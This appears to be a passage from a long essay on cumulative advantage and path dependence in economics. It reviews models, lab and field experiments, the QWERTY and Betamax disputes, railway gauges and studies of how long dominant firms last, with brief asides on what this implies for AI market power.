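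In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) found another reason for leads to grow, even when the firms' combined profit is fixed and both spend the same amount. His firms choose only between two lines of research. If they follow the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap doesn't change. That suits the leader, but the laggard can catch up only if their results differ, so it has a reason to try the other line even if that line is slightly less promising.

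Suppose the better line works 50 percent of the time and the worse one 48 percent. If the leader takes the better line and the laggard the worse one, the laggard gains a step with probability 0.5 × 0.48, or 24 percent, and falls back a step with probability 0.5 × 0.52, or 26 percent. The gap widens slightly on average, but taking a different line gives the laggard a chance of catching up. In Cabral's equilibrium neither firm is fully predictable, because the leader would copy a laggard whose choice it could predict, but the laggard picks the worse line more often than the leader does.

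The result is fairly delicate. If one line is much better, both firms take it, and the gap doesn't change. Cabral first proves the result for a leader that is already far ahead. He extends it to smaller leads only under extra assumptions, including that the firms care either very little about future profits or almost as much as they do about present ones. All his proofs are for two firms. He compares the leader to a yacht that protects its lead by copying its only opponent's course. A yacht can't copy several opponents that are on different courses.

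### Learning, forgetting and leaving

Learning by doing gives firms a reason to compete for each customer, because every sale makes the next one cheaper to supply. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that sell slightly different products to a series of buyers and account for this learning when they set prices. A sale is worth more to a firm than its price, since it also keeps the other firm from learning. Under certain conditions, dominance then reinforces itself. Cabral later explained that the cause is again combined profit, which is higher when one firm has a large cost advantage than when two firms with equally low costs undercut each other.

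Those conditions don't always hold. Cabral and Riordan constructed counterexamples in which a firm learns everything it can from two sales. They also showed that when dominance grows with the length of the lead, firms would be better off without learning, although society benefits from it. The likely reason is that firms charge so little to win early sales that they give up the future gains from learning.

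A learning curve that flattens out should help a laggard, because the laggard eventually reaches the lowest cost too. Suppose costs stop falling once a firm has sold 500 units, and the leader sells 80 units a year and the laggard 20. The leader reaches the lowest cost in about six years and the laggard in 25, after which the leader has no cost advantage.

Firms also lose experience, however, as skilled workers leave and routines go unused. If each firm loses 10 percent of its experience a year, a laggard with 20 sales a year never accumulates more than 200 sales' worth, because at that level it loses as much as it gains. The leader, with 80 sales a year, can approach 800, so it still reaches the bottom of the learning curve and stays there. This loss of experience turns a temporary advantage into a lasting one, though a leader that lost its customers would lose its experience too.

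David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues (2010) studied learning and forgetting together in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*. They found that forgetting doesn't simply undo learning. The long-run result can range from a modest lead to complete dominance, depending on the strength of each, and the same market can sometimes settle into more than one pattern.

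In most of these models the laggard stays in the contest however far it falls behind, so a run of good luck can always bring it back. Cabral and Riordan also considered firms that can avoid their running costs by closing down. A leader may then cut its price further than would otherwise be profitable, because each sale the rival loses also makes it more likely to quit. If it quits, the leader no longer faces an experienced rival, and any new challenger has to start with no experience and high costs.

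## Experiments on whether success breeds success

Models show what compounding could do if their assumptions hold. Records of past success can't by themselves separate the effects of compounding from those of talent, but experiments can. Researchers can hand out early success at random, so that the recipients are no more talented on average than anyone else. They can also start the same market several times and see whether the same products win.

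### One market, run eight times

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that ran the same market several times on a music website. Visitors, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. The largest group, of about 1,400 people, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, called "worlds", had about 700 people each. They also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

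The researchers did this twice, with 14,341 participants in all. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random positions, and in the second the most downloaded songs came first. The download counts strongly affected which songs people tried. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that visitors to the worlds in the first experiment had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the current favorite and a 7 percent chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the second experiment the chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent.

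Popular songs therefore pulled further ahead. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads, 0.5 if half the songs share all the downloads equally, and close to 1 if a single song has them all. In the second experiment it was 0.19 among people who couldn't see the counts, and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. In the worlds of the first experiment it was between 0.28 and 0.42. Some of the increase from the first experiment to the second may come from the layout, since people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list even if they don't care what others think.

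The worlds also had different hits. Salganik and colleagues judged a song's quality by its popularity among the people who couldn't see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The differences between worlds were about 50 percent larger in the second experiment, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

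Quality still mattered a great deal on average. A song's average rank across the eight worlds of the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with its average rank in the second. Luck strongly affected how a song did in any one world, but much of it canceled out over eight. A real market runs only once, so its luck doesn't average out.

Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality was about the same, but this version's two worlds differed less from each other, probably because each visitor listened to about twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The typical visitor to the original site listened to one song and downloaded nothing. Early luck probably matters less where people have more at stake and look around before they choose.

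None of the worlds came close to winner-take-all, at least by the Gini coefficient. The coefficient leveled off as more visitors arrived, and the researchers would not have expected a longer run to change it much. But they expected influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and recommendations from friends.

### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts also tested whether false popularity can become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, they swapped the download counts of popular and unpopular songs. Later visitors' downloads were added to the false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real.

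The upside-down ranking did not last, however. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalyzed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) and reported that the better songs recovered most of the lost ground and still seemed to be gaining when the experiment ended. The two findings are compatible because a false reputation can increase a song's downloads without keeping it on top.

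Van de Rijt's condition for lock-in is the same as in Arthur's urns. If a share x of past choosers picked the worse option, that share will tend to fall unless the next person picks it with a probability of at least x. Suppose that only 15 percent of people would choose song A over song B without knowing what others chose, but that 95 percent of the first choosers happen to take A. If later visitors weigh their own taste and the crowd's equally, at first 55 percent of them choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share. By the time that share is down to 75 percent, only 45 percent of newcomers choose A.

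If people weigh the crowd's choice and their own taste in this way, the better song eventually recovers unless they ignore their own taste completely. But recovery can be extremely slow. Let w be the weight that people give to the crowd. After n choices, the amount by which A's share exceeds 15 percent is, on average, proportional to n raised to the power −(1 − w). If the first 100 people made the mistake and w is 0.5, B takes the lead after about 520 choices. If w is 0.9, it takes about 390,000 choices, and a market might close long before then.

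In the experiments that van de Rijt reanalyzed, people followed the crowd too rarely for a mistake to last. The best known are Solomon Asch's from the 1950s, in which subjects had to say which of three lines matched another line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Subjects repeated the wrong answer 37 percent of the time. That rate, often cited as evidence of how easily people conform, is too low to keep a wrong answer unanimous, because every later person would have to repeat it. When a single person before them had given the right answer, subjects chose the wrong one only 9 percent of the time.

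Another experiment was a guessing game in which copying could be rational. Each subject drew a colored ball from an urn and guessed which of two urns it was, after seeing the earlier guesses but not the earlier balls. If several people have already guessed the same urn, a rational player should ignore a contrary ball and guess that urn too. The next player should do the same, so a mistake could continue forever. In practice, enough subjects trusted their own ball to end the copying.

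Most of these experiments were too short to show a full recovery. Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer one, again giving the worse options a false lead, and the better option ended up ahead in every trial.

The results apply only where popularity is no more than a hint about quality. Van de Rijt deliberately left out cases in which people can't easily find the unpopular option, suffer for choosing it, or get less from it because few others use it. A song sounds the same however many people have downloaded it, so the music experiments had no network effects.

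### Choosing a network in the laboratory

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) tested a market with network effects. Their subjects chose between two competing platforms, one better than the other, and did best when they all chose the better one. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), the subjects never got stuck on the worse platform in 60 runs, including some in which it was the only platform for the first third of the time.

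*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) reports much the same result from later experiments. When the platforms differed mainly in quality, everyone moved to the better one, even where theory allowed both to survive. Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), summarized the original study by saying that the market always goes to the superior platform.

This goes further than the evidence. Bozzo (2009), an economics blogger, objected that the experiment's payoffs left out learning by doing and the accessories and services that build up around a popular product. With learning by doing, a new platform starts out worse than it will eventually be, so even a group that moved to it together would lose at first. Bozzo thought it would be easy to choose payoffs, like those in Arthur's model, that would quickly lock subjects in.

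A later experiment supports part of this objection. *Platform selection in the lab* (2014) first repeated Hossain and Morgan's result almost perfectly, then raised some of the payoffs for combinations of choices that are not equilibria, such as a group divided between the platforms. Each player's best response to the others stayed the same, but the players now failed to coordinate. So people can leave a worse network together when the comparison is plain and the payoffs encourage it, but seemingly minor changes to the payoffs can stop them.

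### Small gifts of success

In the remaining randomized experiments, researchers gave some people a little success on real websites. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with a news site similar to Reddit and manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Some comments got an up-vote as soon as they appeared, some got a down-vote and the rest got neither.

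According to the study's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, a planted up-vote increased the likelihood of positive ratings by 32 percent and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes this as path dependence.

Planted down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes but, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, even more up-votes, and the down-voted comments ended up with about the same rating as the untouched ones. Muchnik and his colleagues thought that any planted vote drew more people into voting, and that people on the site preferred to vote up.

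Van de Rijt and three coauthors (2014) tried the same idea on four sites. They gave money to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, "very helpful" ratings to product reviews on Epinions, awards to highly productive Wikipedia editors, and signatures to petitions on Change.org. They chose the recipients at random and counted only later success that came from other people. The sample sizes come from Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, and the percentages from University College London's press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014):

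| Site | Sample | Gift | Later success | Without gift | With gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 200 projects | A donation | A further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | 305 reviews | A "very helpful" rating | Another such rating within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 editors | An award | Another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 200 petitions | 12 signatures | A further signature | 52% | 66% |

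The effect was largest on Kickstarter, where projects with a gift received an average of 2.49 further donations, compared with 1.11 for the others. One donation thus led to about 1.38 more, including any that the later donations attracted in turn. If every donation directly brought in m others, the total would be m + m² + m³ and so on, or m/(1 − m), which is 1.38 when m is about 0.58. The chain died out because each donation directly brought in fewer than one more on average.

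The researchers also tested whether a bigger gift does more good. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32 percent of projects without a gift attracted a donation, compared with 74 percent of those given a gift by one donor and 87 percent of those given gifts of the same size by four donors. The first donor added 42 percentage points. The next three together added 13, an increase that was not statistically significant. The 100 percent ceiling explains some of this flattening but not all of it, because the first donor multiplied the odds of attracting a donation by about six, while the other three together multiplied them by a little more than two.

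Visitors may take even a single donation as a sign that a project is serious, and a fourth adds little to that. The original researchers concluded, in a passage that Healy quotes, that cumulative advantage may not be able to produce extreme inequality without differences in quality or a structural advantage.

### How strong is the feedback?

The petition result was the weakest of the four. Petitions with 12 extra signatures went on to attract an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To get a clearer answer, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions of their own (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016). All asked American states to raise taxes to reduce inequality. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from a pool of volunteers.

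Petitions that started with 5 signatures attracted an average of 4.13 more, and those that started with 59 attracted 4.49 more. Many of these new signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321. Without these repeat signers, the averages were 0.47 and 0.81. The effect was statistically significant but tiny, at about one more signature for every 150 added at the start.

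The larger petitions' lead grew in absolute terms, from 54 signatures to about 54.4, but shrank in relative terms, from nearly 12 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If growth were proportional to size, the petitions with 59 signatures should have attracted nearly 12 times as many new signatures as those with 5. They attracted 1.09 times as many, or 1.7 times as many excluding repeat signers, which corresponds to growth exponents of about 0.03 and 0.2 respectively.

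That is far below the exponent of about 1.25 that Golosovsky found for citations. One reason may be that the petition experiment measured only the effect of seeing a larger number of signatures. The donated signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, and because they came from the researchers, they brought no extra supporters who might share it with friends. Citations, by contrast, also bring a paper new readers, because researchers often discover papers through the works that cite them. The citation figure may also overstate feedback, because better papers attract more citations both early and late.

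Domination requires an exponent above 1, and neither of the experiments that varied the size of the gift found one close to that. But both used very small numbers. A petition with 59 signatures is still obscure, and feedback might become stronger again once a petition reaches the front page or the evening news. The music experiments hint at this, since listing songs by popularity greatly increased inequality.

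### Grants, prizes and who stays in the contest

Experimenters can give small donations to randomly chosen Kickstarter projects, but nobody awards million-dollar research grants at random. The cutoff for winning a grant comes close to random assignment, because the last application funded is usually about as good as the first one rejected. If the two applicants' careers then diverge, the grant is probably the reason.

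Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants who scored just above and just below a funding cutoff. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the winners later received more than twice as much funding as the losers. This was partly because winners had more resources to put into further applications, and partly because losers stopped competing.

More money did not necessarily lead to better work. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. They compared 561 who narrowly won a grant, worth $1.3 million on average over five years, with 623 who narrowly missed. Beforehand, the two groups had been indistinguishable on everything the researchers measured, including publications and citations.

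Over the next ten years, the near-miss scientists who stayed in the NIH system published as many papers as the winners, and a larger share of their papers were hits, meaning that they were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near-miss group's papers were hits, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners'. The near-miss group was also ahead in the second five years.

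The near-miss group may have done better because the setback drove out its weaker scientists. A year after the decision, the share of scientists still active was about 11 percentage points lower in the near-miss group than among the winners. If those who left were mostly the weakest, the group's average would rise even if nobody had improved. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with many papers and few hits until both groups had lost the same proportion of their members. The near-miss scientists were still ahead, so the setback itself may have improved their work, perhaps by teaching them something or making them try harder. A stricter statistical method also gave an estimated improvement of 34 percent in citations per paper, but this result was only just statistically significant.

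The scientists who missed out also caught up in funding. In the first five years they received $0.29 million less from the NIH than the winners, a small gap next to a $1.3 million grant, and in the second five years there was no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Bol and his coauthors' finding. Part of the explanation may be that the gap they found arose partly because some losers stopped competing, while Wang and colleagues' main comparison leaves out people who gave up on NIH funding.

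In a newer British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) followed 814 finalists in a competition for early-career awards. Winners later brought in considerably more research income than the other finalists, but overall they did not publish more or receive more citations. Female winners did receive more citations than women who had missed out, perhaps because of the extra support that came with the awards.

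This study gives weaker evidence than a comparison at the cutoff. Stavropoulou and Viney adjusted for known differences between applicants, such as age and earlier funding, but the judges may have seen strengths that the data don't record. The researchers also left out 45 losers who had won a similar award elsewhere, which probably made the remaining losers look less successful than losers in general and so exaggerated the benefit of winning.

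A prize can also change how people see work that already exists. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang (2014) studied American scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment. They took articles that the scientists had published beforehand, which the appointment could not have improved, and compared their citations with those of similar articles by other scientists. Citations rose after the appointment, but only slightly and for a short time. The effect was larger when the quality of an article was harder to judge and when the scientist had been less well known. The study directly tests Merton's original idea, and it suggests that a famous name does bring extra credit, but only a modest amount.

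The most lasting effect in these studies is that people leave. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by about 13 percentage points. Only those who stayed could make up the lost ground, which is also why exit matters in the rivalry models.

The online experiments were too short to show much about whether an early lead is permanent. The gaps on Kickstarter, Epinions and Wikipedia lasted until the researchers stopped counting, which was after two weeks on Epinions and five months on Wikipedia. The music site offered the same 48 songs for less than three months at a time, so no better band could arrive and listeners didn't have time to tire of the hits. In a longer experiment, leaders might have lost their place for reasons like these.

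Leaders in these experiments also had no way to harm their rivals. A band couldn't delete another band's songs, and the founders of a Kickstarter project couldn't use their first donation to shut down another project. The better options in van de Rijt's experiment recovered because people could still choose them. A leader able to remove the alternatives could prevent that recovery, even if early success helped it as little as it helped the petitions.

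## Historical cases of lock-in and the dispute over them

Some technical standards have lasted for more than a century, but nobody can rerun their history from a different starting point. Economists have therefore argued for forty years over the best-known case, the QWERTY keyboard.

### David's account

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers have a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had built a typewriter whose typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed when a typist struck two keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys, which were originally in alphabetical order, to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the firearms maker Remington agreed to manufacture the machine. It sold slowly, and according to David, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at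 the start of the 1880s.

Rivals soon offered machines without typebars that could jam. Some had a layout whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists would have had to relearn a skill.

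David added that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". His evidence was a keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to it supposedly gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

### The typing tests

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis searched for experiments comparing QWERTY with Dvorak's keyboard layout. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reported finding almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse, and they described the search again in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard, raising their average speed from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 percent. Another 18 typists practiced on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent.

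But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, so some of the early improvement counted as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on studies of this kind and reportedly ran this one himself.

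A later government test favored QWERTY. Ten typists practiced on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to reach their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. In a 1973 study, six typists were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. With that gain, a typist would need 4,000 hours of work, about two years, to make up the training time. All these samples are tiny, but none of the later results shows a Dvorak advantage close to the one the Navy reported.

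The tests undermine the case for retraining experienced typists, but they are much weaker evidence about beginners, who have nothing to unlearn. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent, which they regard as no clear advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that even a small advantage should win customers in an ordinary market, so something must be keeping them from switching. The most likely obstacle is that nearly every keyboard a new typist will encounter is QWERTY, though a gain of a few percent may also be too small for most people to care about.

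Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed a popular story that QWERTY won because of one typing contest in 1888. There were many contests, and typists on other keyboards won some of them. In 1889 a man using a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout, typed 142 words a minute for five minutes. This evidence refutes the story of one decisive contest, but it also weakens the idea that QWERTY won because it was faster. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's main explanation, the typing lessons. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years when QWERTY took over.

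### A good solution to an old problem

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, answered that his critics had missed the point. Past events can determine which of two equally good outcomes occurs, so path dependence doesn't require a bad one. And where network effects are strong, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market picks the best option, so he thought anyone who claims it did should have to prove it. This is a reasonable defense of path dependence in general, but it doesn't support the factual claim that QWERTY was the wrong system, which relied heavily on the Navy's figures. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, accused David and others of disowning their claims about market failure while still drawing policy conclusions from them.

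In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Neil Kay examined whether the QWERTY layout had been any good in the first place. On the early Remingtons the typebars hung in a circle, and neighboring bars were the most likely to jam. Kay counted how often letters with neighboring typebars on an 1896 Remington occur together in *A Tale of Two Cities*. He found 158 cases, or about one every 860 words. There would have been one every 14 words with the keys in alphabetical order and one every 27 with Dvorak's layout.

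QWERTY was an excellent layout for that machine, but it stayed in use after typewriters with a different mechanism replaced the machine in the early twentieth century. In 2011 Kay took this as strong support for path dependence, because the layout had outlasted the problem it solved. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that a clever design is not a historical accident, and that QWERTY has survived partly because it lets typists alternate hands on common letter combinations.

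The first argument depends on what "accident" means. David uses the word for any cause unrelated to what later matters, however sensible it was at the time, and typebar jams have nothing to do with laptops. The evidence on alternating hands is limited, since it covers only the ten most common pairs of letters and the five most common triples. That evidence also doesn't explain the French keyboard. Kay's earlier work traces the French, German and Italian versions to the same effort to keep rare letter pairs together in the typebar circle. French typists must still reach up to the top row for A, one of their most common letters, while the much rarer Q is in the home row.

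### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the quarrel was about what a case of path dependence has to prove. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims:

- **First degree:** an early choice lasts but does no harm. Someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. George Stephenson could not foresee that later engineers would want a broader railway gauge, and changing it now would cost more than it would save.
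- **Third degree:** people knew of a better alternative that was worth its cost, and still failed to take it. This would have happened with video recorders if most early buyers had preferred Sony's Betamax but bought the rival VHS because each wrongly thought the others preferred it.

Only the third is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis knew of no proven case. They think such cases are rare because anyone who can organize the move to a better technology stands to profit from it. In the earlier example, technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 per user, while B is worth 7 and gains 0.2. If somebody owned B, they could pay the first adopter 3 to choose it, the second 2.8, and so on. After paying 15 adopters a total of about 24, the owner could stop. By the hundredth adopter, B would be worth 17 more than A to the next buyer, and the owner could charge for that. This only works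 if somebody owns B and realizes how good it will become.

The small coal wagons on Britain's railways may be a case of third-degree path dependence. According to research by Scott that Puffert summarizes, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But many of the old wagons belonged to the coal mines, and regulations required the railways either to carry them or to pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone, which happened only after the state took over both the mines and the railways following the Second World War. The case qualifies as third-degree only if changing the ownership rules earlier would have cost less than it saved, which Scott did not work out.

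A case can fail the test and still involve a very durable lead. Suppose a rival network would be worth 40 more to each of an incumbent's 1,000 users, but switching would cost each of them 50. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, it is efficient for everyone to stay, so the incumbent keeps all 1,000 users and there is no market failure. If the switching cost rises to 500, the incumbent is even more secure, and there is still no market failure. The argument about AI power depends mainly on whether others have the means to dislodge a leader. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, a ruler who could not be dislodged, but whose rise nobody could have foreseen, would be a case of second-degree path dependence.

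Puffert notes that the three degrees also leave out who wins. If two video formats are equally good, which one prevails matters a great deal to the companies that own them, even though it doesn't affect efficiency.

### Videotape, track and reactors

Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA brought out a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis credit the longer playing time, which came from a bigger cassette. Puffert describes research by Cusumano and colleagues that also credits JVC, which developed VHS, for sharing the format with several large competitors. Other firms then joined because they expected VHS to win. Video rental shops, which preferred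 the more common format, appeared too late to explain how VHS got ahead, but they help explain why Sony eventually gave up.

The market therefore had increasing returns, but they favored the latecomer. A two-year lead gave little advantage because the market had barely started to grow and most eventual buyers had yet to choose.

Puffert (2001) argues in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* that chance affected both which railway gauge came first and how far each one spread. Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, an early model for railways elsewhere, proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. By the 1870s six gauges were in wide use in North America. When long-distance traffic grew, the companies cooperated to convert their track, and a single standard emerged quickly. Spain still has its own gauge, partly because conversion would cost an estimated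 $5 billion. Railways have often replaced a local gauge, but wherever countries have settled on a single gauge, it has been one of the earliest.

Nuclear power shows how hard it is to prove that the wrong technology won. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, became dominant because the United States had already developed it for submarines and wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear energy quickly during the Cold War. Engineers then learned most about the design they were building, which made it the sensible choice for the next plant. Cowan gave scientific reasons to think that other designs might have been better with as much development, but they never received it, so nobody can test the claim. Liebowitz and Margolis raise the same objection to the claim that electric cars would have beaten gasoline ones if engineers had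 spent the twentieth century improving batteries.

### Standards that outlive their owners

In several of these cases, the standard lasted much longer than anyone's control of it. Sholes sold his rights in the typewriter for a fixed sum in 1873. Neither he nor Remington ever patented the QWERTY layout, which appears in an 1878 patent only as part of a drawing, so competitors could copy it for free. Galbraith and Kay, who found only a few minor references to keyboard design in about 600 of the inventors' letters and other papers, believe that Sholes and his partner, James Densmore, were protecting a trade secret. But the partners would also have written little about the layout if they thought it was unimportant.

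The original Remington company, which introduced the QWERTY keyboard, sold its typewriter business in 1886, before the layout had become the standard. Early in the twentieth century, Underwood overtook the Remington brand with a machine that had the same keyboard but let typists see what they were typing. Lock-in to QWERTY made it easier for customers to leave Remington, because typists could change brands without relearning the layout.

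IBM launched its PC in 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Both suppliers were free to sell to other companies, and Compaq and many others were soon making compatible computers. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new internal design that rivals would have to license, but most kept using the old one. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005, but computers descended from its design remained standard in offices around the world.

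Microsoft and Intel gained far more from the IBM PC than IBM did, because almost every manufacturer of compatible machines needed their products. A lasting standard gives its owner lasting power only if the owner controls a part that others need and cannot make themselves. If companies all adopted one standard for connecting AI systems to their software, it could last for decades while making it easier to replace one AI system with another. The owner of a system with an ability that no competitor could reproduce would be in a position more like Microsoft's.

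### How the famous cases became famous

People know about QWERTY and Stephenson's gauge because both are still in use. David wrote in 1985 that his story could not establish how much of the world works this way. In 1999 he went further, saying that keyboards and gauges are useful illustrations but not typical, because most such arrangements face disruption more often.

The critics also choose their examples selectively. Liebowitz and Margolis list technologies that gave way to better ones, such as mainframes to personal computers and typewriters to computers. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whose laboratory subjects never got stuck on the worse platform, pointed to the "dearth of examples" outside the laboratory. In a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they concluded that the danger of getting stuck exists mainly in the minds of theorists. But the critics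 count a case only if the product that lasted was inferior. The reactor case shows how hard that is to establish, so the lack of proven mistakes is weak evidence that leads don't last.

None of these lists can show how often an early leader stays ahead. A fair sample of home video formats from the 1970s would include Betamax and VHS, but also Cartrivision, V-Cord, AutoVision and the VX-100, which all failed.

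## How long dominant firms last

Economists and marketing researchers have tried to collect fairer samples than the lists of famous cases, but their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Some measured how long companies survive, some how long leaders stay in front, and others the largest firms' combined share of business, whichever firms those are.

### The death rate of companies

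In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a standard financial database, and as dead when it stopped. Half of the companies disappeared within about ten years. Estimates of this half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, but the lowest comes from a method that ignores companies still alive when the data ended.

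The death rate was about the same at every age, so a company that had been in the database for forty years was roughly as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been there for five. With a half-life of ten years, about 7 percent of the remaining companies disappear each year, leaving half after ten years, a quarter after twenty and about 3 percent after fifty. British figures fit this pattern well. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), 19 of 1,513 companies survived for 70 years from 1948. A constant death rate with a half-life of 11 years would have left 18.

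Older companies were not, on the whole, safer than younger ones, which suggests that survival itself didn't bring compounding advantages. But companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer. The curve fitted by Daepp and coauthors also leaves about 10 percent of companies alive after fifty years, rather than 3 percent. Some of that excess is probably an error, because the database includes suspiciously few deaths before 1975.

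Most of these deaths were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 percent of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. If only bankruptcy and liquidation counted as deaths, and they continued at the same rate, the half-life would be about 125 years instead of 10. Another 28 percent have no stated cause, and counting all of those as failures too would reduce the half-life to 28 years.

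An acquisition also makes the buyer bigger. If one company bought all its competitors, the database would record each purchase as a death, even though the industry had become a monopoly. A high death rate among companies is therefore weak evidence that power disperses. Most of the 25,000 companies never led an industry, so evidence about dominance has to come from studies of leaders.

### How long a lead lasts by luck

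In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), the economist Dennis Mueller studied whether differences in companies' profit rates persist. Sutton (2004) notes in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* that Mueller admitted his conclusion about their persistence was subjective. Economists can disagree, for example, about whether twenty years at the top is a long time. To address this problem, Sutton calculated how long a market leader would last if its lead were as likely to shrink as to grow.

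Dominant firms often last surprisingly long. Suppose a firm is five steps ahead of its nearest rival, and each year a coin toss moves the gap one step up or down. There is a 67 percent chance that the rival won't have caught up within 25 years, and only after about 55 years is it more likely than not to have done so. Anyone who watched such a leader for a whole career would probably credit it with some special strength, even though only chance changed the gap.

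Sutton compared this kind of random walk with yearly market shares in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there, and he found only one that involved leading firms. Over one 15-year period, the second-largest firm overtook the leader in 11 industries, while his simulations predicted 14.7. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the simulations allowed for about 9 to 19. But for two of the four starting dates he used, the shortfall was too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

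Another of Sutton's tests needs no estimate of how much market shares usually move. If two firms are level and the gap between them then follows a random walk, there is a one-half chance that they cross again in the second half of the remaining period. Sutton could apply this test to 18 industries, so he expected such a crossing in nine of them, but he found one in only five. A count that low would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. In the version he published in 2007, Sutton concludes that leaders in at least some industries last longer than the random walk predicts.

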